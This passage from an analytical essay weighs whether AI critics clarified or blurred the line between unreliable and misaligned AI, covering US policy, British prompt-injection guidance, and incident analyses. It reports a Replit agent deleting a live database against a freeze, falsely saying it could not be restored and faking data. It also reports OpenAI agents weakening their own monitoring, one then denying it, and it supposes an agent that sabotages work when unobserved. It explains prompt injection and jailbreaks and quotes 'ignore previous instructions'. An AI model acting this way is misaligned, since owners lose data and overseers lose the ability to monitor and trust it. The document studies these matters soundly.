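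Marcus and Altman would also have licensed different systems. Marcus focused on how many people a system would reach, while Altman wanted a threshold based on computing power or, preferably, capability. Altman also said licensing was not meant for what models could do in 2023. A weak chatbot with 100 million users would need a review under Marcus's rule but might not need one under Altman's.

The senators came closest to proposing a test of reliability when Blumenthal suggested that independent laboratories publish scorecards of models' accuracy, like nutrition labels on food. Altman called it a great idea. Marcus agreed but warned that a good score means little if the test questions were in the training data, so scientists would need to know what data a model had been trained on.

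### The White House after GPT-5

By August 2025, some White House advisers thought fears of advanced AI were overdone. David Sacks, then President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong" two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, which many users found disappointing. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes the post at length, and *David Sacks is correct* (2025), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces its opening with approval.

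Sacks wrote of "wondrous progress" and strong improvement, but he rejected the prediction of a "rapid take-off", in which one model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a superintelligence. He wrote that the leading models instead had similar scores, kept overtaking one another and were developing different strengths. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further, writing on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

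Sacks's evidence shows that no company had a runaway lead in August 2025, but it doesn't show that none ever will. It has little bearing on alignment, since five competing companies could each build a misaligned system. Sacks also wrote that models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function" and that people had to verify their output. The need to verify output doesn't support the claim about objectives, because an unreliable agent can still do things its operators never authorized, as agents did in the British hacking exercises of July 2026.

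All this resembles what Marcus had been writing about AGI, but he doesn't seem to have been the source. In his newsletter post *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus complained that the White House took its cues from podcasts, including All-In, which Sacks co-hosts, and that the hosts had refused to let him give a rebuttal. If he is right, the White House was hearing mainly from people who disagreed with him.

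Marcus agreed with the advisers that AGI would not arrive in Trump's second term. He wrote the post after Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had pushed back the scenario's dates, to Krishnan's annoyance. Marcus thought the country had built its policy and much of its economy around a myth. He wanted that policy reconsidered, but he did not argue that AI needs no oversight. In 2024 he had thought even a 5% chance of being wrong about AI's limits was reason to prepare at once. Narayanan and Kapoor had likewise told readers not to treat one disappointing model as support for their views.

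Krishnan's "proven wrong" also looks premature. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026.

### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public because of what it could do in cyberattacks without human help. In *The U.S. has 1,200 AI bills and no good test for any*, a Fortune article, Sonnenfeld, Marcus and Henriques (2026) wrote that the scare had reportedly prompted the White House to consider vetting advanced models before release, as the FDA vets drugs. They noted that Marcus had proposed this to the Senate in 2023. But by their account officials acted because a model was too capable, whereas Marcus had told the senators mostly about systems that didn't work properly.

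Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects". The delay reportedly followed calls from Sacks, who had left his post by then, and from other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Trump signed a narrower order on 2 June.

In *When dreams for AI sanity come true*, Marcus wrote that it was "thrilling to see a dream come true", though he said he couldn't take credit for causing it. He thought the order was very much along the lines of his first proposal to Kennedy. He didn't name the order, but he was writing on the day Trump signed it and "just over three years" after the hearing, which fits 2 June.

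The text of the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a much weaker scheme. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order also states that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing.

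| | Marcus's proposal, 2023 | The order, June 2026 | MONITOR Act, a bill of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems | Those about to reach a very large public | Those with advanced cyber capabilities | Advanced AI models |
| Government review | Before wide release | Up to 30 days, before other trusted partners get the model | Before release |
| Compulsory? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Power to stop a system | Refuse a licence, or recall it later | None | Refuse approval |

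The law professor's case shows how much the two schemes differ. Under Marcus's review, someone would have had to consider how often a chatbot invents accusations. The order doesn't cover a chatbot that is bad at hacking, even if it invents accusations every day. A month after Trump signed the order, Krishnan, who was leaving his job, told the Financial Times, "There will not be an FDA for AI", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’*. Marcus had made the FDA comparison when he welcomed the order.

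The order is closer to the Fortune article that Marcus had co-written two and a half weeks earlier. The article proposes a test for AI bills in which legislators first replace "AI" with "software" and ask whether existing law would already deal with the harm. If it would, an agency should explain how the law applies, and no new law is needed. If it wouldn't, legislators weigh how much harm the bill prevents and how it helps national security against its effects on innovation and competition. They then check that the bill targets whoever can prevent the harm, that people can't avoid it by switching to unregulated models, that lawmakers can revise it, and that an agency can enforce it.

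Sonnenfeld and colleagues argued that mandatory approval of the most advanced models failed this test because most harms arise when someone puts a model to use, people could turn to openly available models instead, and no federal agency yet had the skill to evaluate models. They thought a version limited to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would pass. They also praised Anthropic for voluntarily sharing Mythos with the government and a group of companies.

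The article closely resembles the June order but probably came too late to shape it. It appeared only six days before Trump was due to sign the broader version, and the reported calls from Sacks and others better explain why the June order was narrower.

The article is hard to reconcile completely with what Marcus told Kennedy in 2023, when he proposed a form of mandatory approval. He may have changed his mind or compromised with his co-authors. Marcus explained in *US AI policy is a clumsy mess* that the aim was more to offer a framework than to favour any existing bill.

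The framework's first question would also, as a side effect, tend to lead legislators to leave reliability to existing law and write new rules mainly for dangerous capabilities and, perhaps, misalignment. Existing law already covers many ordinary failures of reliability. Ohio's Supreme Court, for instance, could suspend a lawyer over invented cases without any law about AI. It is much less clear how existing law would apply to an agent that behaves well only while its developers are testing it.

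Congress has since moved back towards compulsory review. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. By early December there were three serious bills on advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

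The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, comes closest to what Marcus asked for because it would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests June's voluntary scheme has become much less voluntary in practice. The White House has also given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Altman proposed independent audits at the 2023 hearing, and Marcus wanted independent scientists to examine systems before release, so the audit requirement can't be attributed to either man in particular.

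These measures share an idea with Marcus's testimony, and he put it to senators early. There is little evidence that he caused any of them, and he didn't claim to have.

### British guidance on prompt injection

Willison's influence on security advice is much easier to document. On 8 December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, one of its technical directors. He uses Willison's term "prompt injection" throughout, links to the September 2022 post that introduced it, and names Willison when recommending a way to limit the damage. He also thanks Johann Rehberger, the researcher whose attacks Willison often writes about.

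The title rejects the comparison with SQL injection that gave prompt injection its name. David C had noticed that many security professionals with website experience assumed prompt injection was SQL injection in a new setting, and so had a similar fix. He thinks it may never have one, because a language model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between data and instructions.

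Willison had compared prompt injection to SQL injection but had not said the same fix would work, so he and David C disagree about the name more than about security. David C has a point about the name, because a web developer who hears "injection" will probably look for a fix that doesn't exist.

David C's alternative is to treat a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them, much as a persuasive visitor might get an office clerk to open the safe. Programmers can normally fix this by making the program check whose authority it is acting on. David C argues that they can't fully fix it in a language model, so they should assume that someone will fool the model and limit the damage that can follow.

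David C therefore advises developers to constrain an agent with ordinary rules that don't depend on a model's judgement. They should assume that an attacker can make the agent use any tool it has, and ask what the worst result would be. Marking untrusted text can make attacks harder, but blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" won't achieve much, because an attacker can reword them endlessly. Developers should also keep logs, since an attacker will probably need several tries and they may spot the failed ones before one succeeds. If the remaining risk is more than the system can tolerate, he says, it "may not be a good use case for LLMs".

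The recommendation he takes from Willison, which comes from a discussion on X with Baibhav Bista, is that when a model reads something from another person, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that opens a stranger's email should then be able to do only what its owner would let the stranger do. The rule is simple, but it limits an assistant that reads a whole inbox, because a single message from a stranger would stop it from sending any private files. Developers can loosen this limit by giving the stranger's message to a separate model that has no tools and can only choose a category from a fixed list, so an attacker could make that model choose the wrong category but could not use it to steal files.

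David C's post is the clearest case of a government body drawing on an independent critic's work. Its advice is close to Willison's, but it doesn't use the phrase "lethal trifecta", so a search of official documents for that phrase alone would miss it. The Economist's editorial had used the phrase but left out the remedy.

Meta has also published an "Agents Rule of Two", whose name echoes Chromium's "Rule Of 2". Willison covered it as one of two interesting new papers on prompt injection and language model security.

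### Buyers

In the NCSC post, David C also advises people choosing security products to beware of any whose makers claim it can "stop" prompt injection, and to look for suppliers who understand how their products reduce it. This is close to Willison's complaint about vendors who boast of catching 99% of attacks, but the post doesn't cite him on that point, and anyone who has bought security software might have reached the same view.

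Some buying rules depend on who made a system, not on how reliable it is. Sonnenfeld and colleagues note that the US defence authorisation act for 2026 bars AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and its parent, High Flyer, from American defence networks. The ban applies however accurate the AI is.

Private buyers' behaviour is also hard to attribute to the critics. Sonnenfeld and colleagues write that 95% of companies' AI pilots never reach production, which seems to support Zitron's argument that businesses can't trust language models with important work. But they also report that only 7% of firms consider their data fully ready for AI. A pilot can fail because the company's records are disorganised, even if the model is good.

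In 2025 Deloitte Australia gave a partial refund for a report that contained invented references. The case fits what Marcus had been writing about hallucinations, but a buyer can find out that a cited work doesn't exist, and ask for money back, without reading a newsletter or knowing why models invent references.

The risk of having to give a refund can make a supplier check its work if the amount is large enough and someone is likely to notice errors. Suppose a firm that skips checking has a 10% chance of having to refund A$100,000 of a A$400,000 fee. Its expected loss is A$10,000, so it should be willing to spend up to that much on checking. Looking up every reference in a report costs far less, but checking whether each source supports its claim could easily cost more.

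## Whether the critics sharpened or blurred the line between unreliable and misaligned AI

A client can get a refund for a report with invented references without learning why the model invented them, but anyone trying to prevent the next failure needs to know why. A backup and a clearer reminder may be enough if an agent deleted a file because it lost track of an instruction, but a reminder won't help if the agent deleted it in pursuit of something its owner doesn't want.

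There is a good case that the independent critics made unreliable AI easier to distinguish from misaligned AI, because they explained how failures happen. Willison traced stolen data to planted text, and Marcus traced broken rules to a program with no stable notion of a rule, so readers could understand these failures without assuming that the AI was scheming. But such explanations could also blur the line, because readers who have seen hundreds of failures attributed to unreliability will probably explain the next one the same way, and may eventually miss a case of misalignment.

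### Two names and what readers guessed

In March 2024 Willison complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, which is persuading a model to break its own rules. He counts an attack as prompt injection only if an application combines a developer's trusted text with untrusted text from someone else. A user who gets a forbidden recipe from a chatbot by pretending that their late grandmother used to read it aloud is jailbreaking.

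Jailbreaking and prompt injection usually have different victims. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the most common result is an embarrassing screenshot. In the prompt injections that worry Willison most, the user is the victim, and the damage depends on what the application can do. A filter trained on jailbreaks might stop the grandmother jailbreak but pass an email containing instructions for an assistant to forward the latest sales figures to a stranger. Willison had also seen people who want uncensored models dismiss prompt injection because they thought it was about censorship. He admits that the attacks overlap, since an application's own rules are often part of the text that an attacker can override.

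Neither attack is misalignment in Christiano's sense, but the distinction still helps with diagnosis. An agent that sends private files to a stranger may have made a mistake, may have an aim of its own, or may be obeying the stranger. Usually only the last case leaves planted text behind. Jailbreaking is closer to alignment because it tests whether the rules a developer trained into a model hold. But a model that gives in is doing what its user wants, and because Christiano's definition has a single operator, it doesn't settle whose wishes should count.

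At least one specialist, Schulhoff (2024), wrote in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* that he had thought of jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection until a conversation on X "completely changed my mind". Another version of his post, Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, lists Willison among the participants and credits him with a thoughtful account of the difference. Schulhoff dated his post a month before Willison's essay, so the conversation persuaded him, not the essay.

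Standards bodies, by contrast, mostly treated jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. Willison noted in January 2024 that a report from NIST, the US standards agency, did so. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two reference lists that security teams use, OWASP's Top 10 for language models and MITRE ATLAS, do the same. Pillar grants that this has some logic, since both attacks work through crafted input. Britain's cybersecurity agency, however, used "prompt injection" as Willison meant it.

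Willison later attributed the drift to people guessing what a new term means instead of looking it up. Readers who had never heard of SQL injection guessed that prompt injection meant injecting a bad prompt into a chatbot. He wrote an essay correcting them, but later wrote, "Nobody read that either." He chose the term "lethal trifecta" in 2025 because nobody can guess what the three things are, and he hoped this would make people look up his description.

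That solved half the problem, because readers can still guess at the meaning from the word "lethal". On a forum about the risks of advanced AI, one commenter objected that stolen data isn't lethal, and found it disturbing that anyone would use the word as though they had never thought about those risks. Another participant replied with an explanation from ChatGPT that security researchers call an action lethal when it does irreversible damage. The commenter hadn't known that usage and accepted it. One misunderstanding is weak evidence, but this commenter cares about the dangers of AI and still thought a phrase about data theft was about death.

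Willison's own language has sometimes blurred the line. In a 2023 talk he proposed giving untrusted text to a separate, quarantined model, which he called "the one that's expected to go rogue". He meant that an attacker would take it over, but "rogue" suggests a model with a will of its own.

Willison's corrections have also made other people's wording more exact. Meta's "Rule of Two", which drew partly on the trifecta, allows an unsupervised agent no more than two of the following: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the power to change things or communicate externally. Willison welcomed the rule because it covers destructive actions as well as data theft. But he objected that Meta's diagram labelled an agent "safe" if it read untrusted input and could change things, since such an agent can still do harm. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

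### From "it makes mistakes" to "it isn't dangerous"

Blurring the line between unreliable and misaligned AI would matter most if it led people to conclude that because AI makes silly mistakes, it isn't dangerous. That follows only if a system must be competent to do serious harm.

An unreliable agent is unlikely to finish a long scheme against its owner, so unreliability gives some protection against misalignment. But that protection shrinks quickly as agents improve, and it doesn't extend to accidents, which can result from a single bad step.

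Prominent critics who draw the conclusion are hard to find. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan came closer when he treated a disappointing model as proof that fears of imminent AGI were wrong. Casey Newton suspected that the critics' readers drew it, and he may be right, but he offered no evidence about them.

Marcus rejects the idea that a stupid or overrated AI can't be dangerous, which he called "a familiar trap" in his reply to Newton. He wrote that a person can doubt that scaling will lead to AGI, doubt the business model, and still think language models are powerful, unreliable and "therefore dangerous". He added that AI sceptics tend to document risks, and that they criticise people who play them down, such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

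This position is coherent and fully answers anyone who uses Marcus to argue that there is nothing to worry about. But his "therefore" makes unreliability a source of the danger, which gives readers little help in thinking about a system that is reliable and has the wrong aim. Marcus also tends to merge the causes. He agreed with Newton that nobody can guarantee that a system will be honest and harmless "rather than sycophantic, dishonest, toxic or biased". A biased system may just be repeating its training data, while a dishonest one, in the ordinary sense of the word, knows that what it says is false. That difference matters a great deal to someone trying to fix the system, though it hardly affects the complaint that nobody can offer a guarantee.

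### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted his live database. According to Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says*, 1,206 records about executives disappeared. The agent's output falsely stated that nobody could restore them, but Replit's rollback function worked. The agent had also generated fake data that hid bugs in the app.

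Gil reported in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that Lemkin called the behaviour "rogue" and "deceptive". The headline of SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) presents a falsehood as both a hallucination, which needs no motive, and a cover-up, which has one.

The incident is easier to judge in parts.

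| What the agent did | If it was unreliable | If it was misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted the live database during a freeze | It lost track of the freeze or of which database it was using | It kept track of the freeze and put its task first |
| Said that nobody could restore the data | It stated a guess as fact | It was discouraging Lemkin from undoing its work |
| Filled the app with invented data | It produced plausible filler where real results were missing | It had learned to make its work look finished |

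The false statement about restoring the data looks more like a mistake than a sign of misalignment. An agent trying to hide the damage would presumably play it down, but this one exaggerated it and rated the severity at 95 out of 100. The invented data is more worrying, because one would expect fake results that hide a bug from a system whose training rewarded work that looked finished. The deletion could be a mistake or a sign of misalignment.

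The agent's confession that it had "panicked" and disregarded clear orders doesn't help much, because a language model can write a convincing apology without access to the cause of what it did. Marcus's account of why models break rules fits the deletion, but it would fit equally well if the agent had kept track of the freeze and ignored it.

Replit treated the incident as a problem of access. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted data from the live database, which was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Willison's principle of limiting what an agent can do also leads to restricting access, which works whether the agent is unreliable or misaligned, because an agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it. The engineer Vanlightly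 also treated the incident as a problem of recovery, and compared it with another in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted a user's files. These responses are sensible, but a company that adopts them may never find out why its agent did what it did.

Fast Company, in an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, concluded that "vibe coders" might overestimate what such agents can do. Four months before the deletion, Willison (2025), in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, had tried to preserve the original meaning of that term as well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had coined it only six weeks earlier for writing software with a model while forgetting that the code exists, and people were already using it for any programming with AI. Willison recommended vibe coding for low-stakes projects, which would seem to exclude work on a live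 database containing months of work.

### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

Researchers could learn more about a failure like Replit's by recreating the situation many times and checking whether the agent fails in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) did this with ordinary test questions in *The Hot Mess of AI*, through a research fellowship run by Anthropic. They wanted to know whether advanced AI will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal.

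They asked a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its answers scatter around that average. The total error is bias² + variance, and they call the share due to variance error-incoherence. It runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, when its mistakes follow no pattern.

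Take two coding agents that each fail 40% of the time on ten tasks. Agent A always completes the same six tasks and always fails the other four. Agent B completes each of the ten tasks in 60% of its runs. Scoring a success as 1 and a failure as 0, much as Hägele and colleagues did for coding tests, gives these results:

| | Total error | Consistent part (bias²) | Scattered part (variance) | Error-incoherence |
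|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent B | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

The owner of Agent B can try again after a failure, while the owner of Agent A should give those four tasks to someone else. Neither result shows what the agent was trying to do. Agent A, for example, may fail its four tasks because it was not trained on the programming language they use.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge, coding and safety questions. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that was scattered. Hard questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were noticeably more scattered. On their blog, Hägele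 and colleagues call the effect of length their most robust finding.

The effect of model size was much less clear. On easy general-knowledge questions, scattered errors made up a smaller share of the larger Qwen3 models' mistakes. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small models were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to reach it consistently.

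Some of this could reflect progress. For an agent that completes each task with probability p, the total error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is p. If Agent B's success rate rose from 60% to 90%, its error-incoherence would rise from 0.6 to 0.9, even though its failures would fall by three quarters.

A forum writer who posts as RobertM makes a similar objection in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. RobertM argues that a system with tiny bias and only slightly larger variance would count as very incoherent, and asks why anyone should find that reassuring. RobertM also argues that a small model's bias comes from lack of ability rather than from having the wrong goal, and that the framework does not account for a model that deceives its testers.

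The last objection seems the most serious. Suppose an agent sabotages its work only when it believes nobody is checking, which it believes in one run out of ten. A tester who doesn't know about the trigger will think the agent fails at random 10% of the time. Ninety percent of its error will count as scatter under the measure, although every failure served the same aim.

One of the researchers replied that their use of the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and that the post overstated some implications for alignment. They now write "error-incoherence" and describe the effect of model size as inconsistent. Willison had the same trouble with "prompt injection", another technical term that readers took in its most obvious sense. *The "Hot Mess" Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* argues that even the narrower term covers at least three kinds of failure with different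 causes and fixes.

In the first version of the blog post, these researchers also warned that "Incoherent AI isn't safe AI", so like Marcus, they did not infer safety from unreliability. They concluded that developers should worry relatively more about reward hacking and badly chosen training goals, because making models better won't correct a goal that was wrong from the start.

Hägele and colleagues cite the Replit deletion as an example of a failure that seems random. Their source is Nolan's (2025) Fortune report, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database, then apologized*. But their method can't classify a single event, because it measures how much outcomes vary across repeated runs, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of Lemkin's project.

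### What OpenAI called "benign"

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later the company described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning roughly that the agents pushed too hard to finish their work, but had no satisfying explanation.

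If the agents took their instructions as permission, they made an honest mistake, like Christiano's assistant who bought apples. If they had instead learned to put finishing the job above staying under supervision, they had the wrong aim, even if nobody intended it and they meant no harm.

The denial is harder to explain as an honest misunderstanding, because an agent that thought it had permission would have no reason to deny what it did. The denial could still have been a hallucination if the agent no longer had a record of its earlier actions. OpenAI could test this by repeatedly asking agents about such actions, with and without the record, while varying the consequences of admitting them. Denials that stopped when agents had the record would point to unreliability, while denials that became more common as the consequences of admitting the actions got worse would be evidence of deception.

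"Benign" also describes only the agent's motive. A company uses monitoring to find out whether an agent's mistakes are innocent, so an agent that weakens monitoring by accident still removes some of the evidence that would show they were.

The critics' published views of similar behaviour suggest different readings of this case. Willison blamed poor isolation for the attacks in the British hacking exercises, and Marcus's account of broken rules would explain the false denial without any hidden motive. Zitron's warning about agents that delete files could support a reading of either unreliability or misalignment. Mowshowitz takes the possibility of wrong aims more seriously than the other three. He also often quotes developers' documents, which would be useful here because his readers would see "benign" next to the company's admission that it couldn't explain what had happened.

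Developers have an incentive to call an incident benign, which reassures customers, but also to call their agents rogue, which may help them escape blame for poor security. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, make the second point about July's break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They argue that calling the agents "rogue" and "autonomous" made OpenAI's security failures look like unpredictable quirks of behaviour, when the usual rules on product safety and corporate responsibility should have applied.

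That is a fair point about blame, but it doesn't identify the cause. A dog's owner is responsible for a bite whether the dog was vicious or startled, but still needs to know which before letting the dog near children. Similarly, isolating an agent, as Willison recommends, doesn't show whether its owner can trust it with more access later.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

Critics of AI safety researchers often say that talk of catastrophe distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and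 a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content.

The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about present harms, which every group rated as more likely than catastrophe. The best evidence of distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment found no such effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so even if the headlines had no effect, about three would be expected to pass an uncorrected 5% test by chance.

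Mowshowitz discussed the study in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*. He wrote that the claim that long-term risks distract from present ones "simply is not true", and complained that Hoes had called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when announcing the results. His conclusion is a bit stronger than that of Hoes, who said in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

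The experiments don't show how newsletters affect their readers. Participants saw five headlines once and answered straight away, while a subscriber may read the same writer for years. The experiments also measured concern, not how politicians spend their time or where research money goes, which is often what people mean by distraction. The more relevant test for the critics would go in the opposite direction and measure how stories about silly mistakes affect worry about misaligned systems. Hoes and Gilardi's main results don't address that effect, and the two researchers didn't ask participants to tell an unreliable agent from a misaligned one.

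Luccioni and LaCroix blame the word "AI". People use it for models, products, whole industries and machines that don't exist yet, and switch between these meanings without saying so. Protesters' posters show killer robots, surveillance cameras and statistics about chatbots' water use. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that criticizing "AI" as a single thing makes it sound like one powerful agent with tendencies of its own, which helps companies that want investors to think their products are that powerful.

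This argument rests on examples, most of them from protests, laws, universities and workplaces. It includes no count of how often critics use the word vaguely and no test of what readers take it to mean. It therefore can't show that newsletters made the confusion worse. Luccioni also isn't a neutral observer, since Marcus named her in 2024 among the critics of language models whom Newton had ignored.

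Marcus, like Ongweso, had accused Newton of treating AI and generative AI as the same thing. His example in that same reply was AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins by combining generative AI with older methods.
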